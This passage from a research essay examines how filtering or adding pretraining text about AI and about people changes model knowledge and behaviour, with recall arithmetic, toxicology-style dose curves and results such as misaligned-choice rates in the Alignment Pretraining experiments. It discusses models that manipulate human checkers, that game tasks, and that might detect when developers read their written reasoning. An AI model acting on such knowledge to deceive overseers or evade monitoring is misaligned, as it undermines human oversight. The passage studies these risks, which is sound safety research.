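Using more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In Friedrich and colleagues' larger check, five zero-dose models had average rates between 14.5% and 19.3%, a standard deviation of about 2 points. At that spread, detecting a one-point rise 80% of the time would take about 60 models per dose. The true spread may be smaller, because that check may contain a copying error and two zero-dose models in another comparison both scored 15.6%. If the standard deviation were half a point, about five models per dose would be enough.

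Tests should also cover any later training the model will receive. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small artificial experiments that varied the share of "misaligned" examples in pretraining. The models then received alignment training, followed by training on one narrow misaligned task. When that task was hard to learn, misbehaviour spread further to other tasks in models that had seen more misaligned examples in pretraining. The ratio of this spread to the change on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. A test before the final stage could have missed this difference. According to the paper, full sweeps of this kind with real language models would need far more compute than is feasible.

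### The benchmark dose

Toxicologists once set limits mainly from the highest tested dose at which they found no significant harm, known as the no-observed-adverse-effect level. This method rewards weak experiments, because a study with fewer animals is less likely to detect harm at a given dose and so can support a higher limit.

The benchmark-dose method, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Food Safety Authority both use, avoids that incentive:

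1. Choose a small rise in harm, called the benchmark response.
2. Fit one or more curves to the results at all tested doses, including zero.
3. Find the dose at which the fitted curve reaches the benchmark response. This is the benchmark dose.
4. Use the lower confidence limit of that dose as the starting point for a safety limit. A poor experiment gives a wide interval and therefore a lower limit.

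Regulators often divide the result by safety factors to allow for differences between animals and people, and among people.

For the image models, the four curves give benchmark doses from 0.10% to 0.62% at a tolerance of one point. To meet the lowest dose, a filter would have to catch about 92% of the unsafe images in the original set. At a tolerance of 0.1 points, it would have to catch 98.2% under the saturating curve and 99.86% under the power law. These figures do not yet include a confidence limit for sampling or training variation, which would make the requirement stricter.

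The choice of tolerance can matter as much as the curve. For harms that are either present or absent, toxicologists often use 10% extra risk, which means harm to a tenth of those who would otherwise have escaped it:

Extra risk = (R(d) − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

With a floor of 16.6%, this standard allows unsafe outputs to reach 24.9%. The saturating curve reaches that level at a share of 4.3%, more than three times the share in the unfiltered images, so the developer would meet the standard without a filter.

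Developers would also need a safety factor when applying results from small test models to large ones. Corpus support in the chess models fell about tenfold as the models improved, so the fraction of examples that raises the odds by a given percentage above the floor also fell about tenfold. A safety factor of ten is therefore a reasonable starting point for a much better model, though nobody has tested whether it would be enough.

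### Which shapes the experiments can rule out

Two doses can show that filtering has an effect, but not the shape of the curve. A third dose can reveal a bend if researchers know how much target text each model read. To distinguish a threshold from a steep curve, researchers need several doses near the suspected threshold.

| Study | Doses | What it shows about shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Rathi and Radford; Glarou and Jaggi | One or more filter settings, with the leftover text not counted | Cannot relate the response to the residual dose |
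| *Alignment Pretraining* | Three levels of text about AI | Too few to identify a shape |
| Souly and colleagues | 100, 250 and 500 planted documents | Suggests a threshold or a steep curve between 100 and 250 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Five shares, including 0.6% | Rules out a straight line, but not a threshold below about 0.5% |
| Shilov and colleagues | At least five known amounts of Spanish, including zero | Rules out a straight line and a threshold at or above 1% |
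| Gu and colleagues | Eight shares of biographies | Supports a threshold for facts that all appear equally often |
| Marosi and Antal, chess | Nine fractions in small models, plus none and all | Rules out a purely logarithmic curve and a threshold at or above 5% |

The table omits Halder and colleagues' fitted power law because it describes damage to general text quality, not knowledge of a target domain. Rathi and Radford's power law relates compute slowdown to label errors, so it doesn't give a safe residual count either.

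Clarke and colleagues used a denser design, though only for fine-tuning. They prepared 17 training sets of 970 examples each, varying the share of examples that showed a model gaming its task from none to all, and trained three models on each set. With a system prompt linked to the bad examples, models trained only on clean examples gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning.

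## Text about people and text about AI systems

Filtering out medicine or weapons-related biology removes a small part of a corpus, and the model still learns almost everything else. Some AI safety researchers want much larger gaps in a model's knowledge, so that a powerful system would know little about human beings, or little about AI and how developers train and monitor it. One set of experiments directly varied the amount of text about AI. For text about people, the evidence is rougher and comes from arithmetic and from models trained on narrow corpora.

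### The case for AI that doesn't model people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine a powerful AI system that designs a city's transport network, with people checking the design before it is built. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

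Their other reasons mostly concern mistakes. A small change could turn a system that understands human psychology into one that manipulates people, so a bug could do more damage. If developers encode human values in a system but get the sign wrong, so that it works against those values, the result could be far worse than a badly specified puzzle solver. Other parties could also try to control such a system by threatening what it values. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

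Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that modelling people is worth doing either very well or not at all, but not all of their reasons require that choice. A check should become more informative as the system learns less about the people doing the checking, so even a filter that misses some documents could help. Such a filter may not prevent manipulation, which may take only a few general facts about people, and those are the facts a filter is least likely to remove. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video, and they didn't propose filtering the web.

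Under a 2020 proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else, including its developers or its own training. Such a system would have too little information about people to deceive them easily.

A system kept ignorant of people and AI would be less useful. It might predict how proteins fold, but it couldn't help with AI safety research, which requires thinking about both people and AI. Its inventions could also make dangerous AI easier to build. Someone would have to specify each useful task without relying on the system to understand people, and such specifications tend to leave out things people care about. People who oversee a system's reasoning and correct it also teach it about themselves, so keeping it ignorant could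 mean giving up a safeguard more valuable than the ignorance.

Developers might filter text about AI to withhold knowledge from a model. Some developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and a model trained on text about this technique may be better at guessing when they are doing so. Developers might also filter to influence behaviour, since a model trained on many accounts of AI turning against people may act that way when told that it is an AI.

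### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the second reason. A team at Geodesic Research trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a stage called midtraining. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action, so a model choosing at random would pick each type 50% of the time.

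Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, and the team had language models write about 15 million documents on the situations in them. The AI chooses the aligned action in half of the documents and the misaligned action in the other half. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so the team used them to test whether the effects spread.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column covers the same models after training on conversations and preferences, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

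| Change to the training text | Synthetic tokens | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 0 | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% | 43% |
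| Aligned AI added throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned AI added after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Filtered, with aligned AI added throughout | 5.5 billion | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The blocklist flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents, and removing them lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%. Adding about 1% of synthetic text on misaligned AI to the unfiltered corpus raised the rate to 51%. Adding the same amount of text on aligned AI lowered it to 9%, a larger drop than filtering produced.

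Half a billion synthetic tokens added at the end of training changed the models' choices more than eleven times as many tokens did when spread throughout training. Half of the data in that last stage was synthetic. A developer who wants to remove text about AI should probably filter the data used last most strictly, although the team didn't test a filter that applied only to that stage.

Later training shrank most of the differences and reversed one. The model with misaligned text throughout ended at 21%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. They trained only one model for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. All four main models became misaligned on other subjects too after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports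 advice, so neither filtering nor added text protected them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation of why such text matters. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Descriptions of AI would then supply some of the Assistant's character, and the paper recommends adding good examples of AI to the training data.

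If they are right, a model trained without text about AI may base the Assistant on other characters, most of them human. That could explain why filtering moved the answers further from 50%, when a model that simply knew less might have guessed. On personality tests, however, the filtered model's answers moved closer to chance, which the team attributes to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

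### What the AI blocklist let through

The blocklist removed any document that contained one of 221 terms, including the names of AI companies, safety organisations and fictional villains such as Skynet. It also removed documents that paired one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with one of 336 mostly negative terms, such as "kills" or "extinction".

A page could mention AI or robots and stay in the corpus if it contained nothing negative and none of the 221 terms. This is why the team says the filtered model retains basic knowledge of AI, although "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the terms that most often triggered the filter. The model also learned to act as an assistant from about two million conversations after pretraining, and the test questions identified it as an AI. The experiment therefore tests attitudes more than ignorance. To measure ignorance,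 researchers would have to ask the filtered model factual questions, such as how developers train a language model or detect deception.

The rules also removed a lot of unrelated text. Two frequent triggers were "agents" with "risk", which also appear together in articles on infectious agents, and "MI" with "risk", since "MI" is also a medical abbreviation for a heart attack. Such matches may be why biology was among the main subjects removed. Even so, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

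The blocklist's recall on the web is uncertain. The team labelled 529 documents by hand, found that 230 showed AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, and designed the list to catch all 230. Even if those 230 had been a fresh random sample, the true recall could be as low as 98.7%, at 95% confidence. If 0.1% of 410 million documents portray AI this way, a recall of 98.7% would miss about 5,300 of them. The true recall may be lower, because the team chose the terms using the same documents.

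### When most of the corpus is the target

Text about people is much harder to filter out because it makes up so much of the web. Assume, for illustration, that 90% of a corpus of 410 million documents concerns people in some way. That is 369 million documents, and a filter with 98% recall misses about 7.4 million of them. Even if the filter never removes a document by mistake, only about 48 million documents remain, so about 15% of the filtered corpus is still about people.

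| Recall | Documents about people left | Largest possible filtered corpus | Share about people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 7.4 million | 48 million | 15% |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 45 million | 8.3% |
| 99.9% | 369,000 | 41 million | 0.9% |
| 99.99% | 36,900 | 41 million | 0.09% |

For a subject that makes up 1% of the corpus, the same 98% recall leaves a residual share of 0.02%. A filter for text about people would need a recall of about 99.998% to reach that level.

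Precision matters a great deal for text about people, although it hardly affects the residual share of a rare subject. At 98% recall and 95% precision, only 29 million documents remain, and a quarter of them are about people. The residual share also depends on how the target is defined. If half of the corpus counts as being about people, 98% recall leaves a share of 2%.

Repetition makes the problem worse. At about 1,200 tokens per document, 48 million documents hold roughly 59 billion tokens. A developer who still wanted to train on 500 billion tokens would have to repeat the filtered corpus more than eight times. Training would then include about 62 million passes over documents about people, a sixth as many as without a filter.

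The shortage of text would also limit what the model could do. Luo and colleagues trained their historical model, TypewriterLM, on a corpus of similar size, which they repeated about two and a half times. It scored 43% on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Scanning errors and old-fashioned language probably account for part of the gap, so it is only a rough measure of the effect of having less text.

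### Traces of the author

Even the documents that remain would contain some information about people, because people wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant note that an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) measured such a trace. He trained small models on the moves of 16 million online chess games, without any information about the players. He then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether White was weak (rated below 1550) or strong (above 2050). The classifier was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same design.

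The model also used this estimate when choosing moves. In games that started from positions reached by random moves, it won 17% of the time against a chess program. When Karvonen shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern for strong players, it won 43% of the time. The random moves had apparently led the model to rate the players as weak and to play like them.

A model can learn to estimate players' skill from chess records, which a topic filter would not recognise as text about people. Some knowledge of people can therefore remain even with no documents about them. But chess skill is only one narrow trait, and estimating it takes far less knowledge of people than deceiving someone does.

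Computer code contains more direct traces of people. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on code. Its developers built a detector to remove personal information, but they warn that the model may still output some. They also let programmers withdraw their code, but copies could remain in other people's projects.

Training on mathematics may come closest to the STEM AI proposal. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without earlier language pretraining. The model still wrote coherent, readable reasoning about a competition problem. Models trained on either mathematics or code did poorly on the other, so their abilities stayed narrow. These comparisons don't measure what the models learned about people from the worked solutions.

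AI systems leave traces in text too. A cut-off year removes discussion of modern AI more thoroughly than a blocklist could, and the pre-1931 corpus used to train talkie should contain almost none. But Levine and colleagues noticed that an earlier version of talkie, after training with Claude as judge, wrote in the list format typical of modern web articles. In Clarke and colleagues' work, a model that answered in German passed on that habit through lists of numbers alone. A filter for text about AI would therefore miss text written by AI on other subjects, which is common on today's web.

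Luo and colleagues tried to keep such influences out of TypewriterLM's later training. Every answer in their training examples came from a passage in a historical document and could contain only words from that passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". Developers of a model without knowledge of people or AI would need similar precautions, since ordinary chat data would teach it about both.

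### Extrapolating from other targets

The experiments on facts, planted documents and incidental mentions used other subjects, so applying them to people or AI is extrapolation.

Judging by exposure counts, a filter could remove most knowledge of particular people but very little knowledge of people in general. If someone appears in 50 documents, a filter with 98% recall would leave one of them on average. In the example above, the model would train on that document eight or nine times, just below the roughly ten exposures that Lu and Zhang's small models needed. But if one leftover document in a thousand describes someone being deceived, the model would train on descriptions of deception about 62,000 times. These would cover many different cases, which should help it learn the general pattern.

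Filtering looks more promising for technical knowledge about AI. If 1,000 documents explain a particular monitoring technique, a filter with the same recall leaves 20. Spread through 500 billion tokens, they would be about 25 billion tokens apart, and the model might forget much of each one before training on the next. A larger model might still learn from them, and so might a model trained on them near the end of its run.

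Planted documents are a closer guide to attitudes about AI, because stories of AI turning against people repeat one pattern, as planted documents do. But the smallest synthetic dose in the Geodesic experiments was half a billion tokens, or roughly 700,000 documents, so the results can't show whether 5,000 leftover stories would have any effect. Unlike a backdoor with a rare cue, these stories also compete with descriptions of helpful machines, some of which the blocklist kept by design.

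Incidental portrayals of AI may influence a model's attitudes less per token than documents devoted to AI. The Geodesic team also tried 5,219 well-known stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These contained 881 million tokens but reduced misaligned choices much less than the synthetic documents did. Many of the stories' tokens describe scenery and plot instead of the AI's conduct. The synthetic documents were also much closer to the test questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incidental text.

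Incidental mentions are probably the largest obstacle to filtering out text about people. A kitchen appliance manual, for example, is written for a reader who has hands, gets hungry and can be burned. Filtering individual tokens would delete much of the manual, and a model might still infer what was missing from scattered hints, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities.

A model can also learn from its prompt about a subject missing from its training data. Levine and colleagues gave models trained only on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991. The models then wrote some correct programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples. A more capable model that had never read about AI might similarly learn a lot about its situation from the instructions and documents users give it.

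Directly varying filter strictness is more practical for text about AI than for text about people. The Geodesic team estimates that each of its models cost about $35,000 to train, so three runs at each of five filtering levels would cost roughly $525,000. Testing every model on factual questions about AI and on the misalignment scenarios would show whether knowledge and attitudes respond to the same dose.
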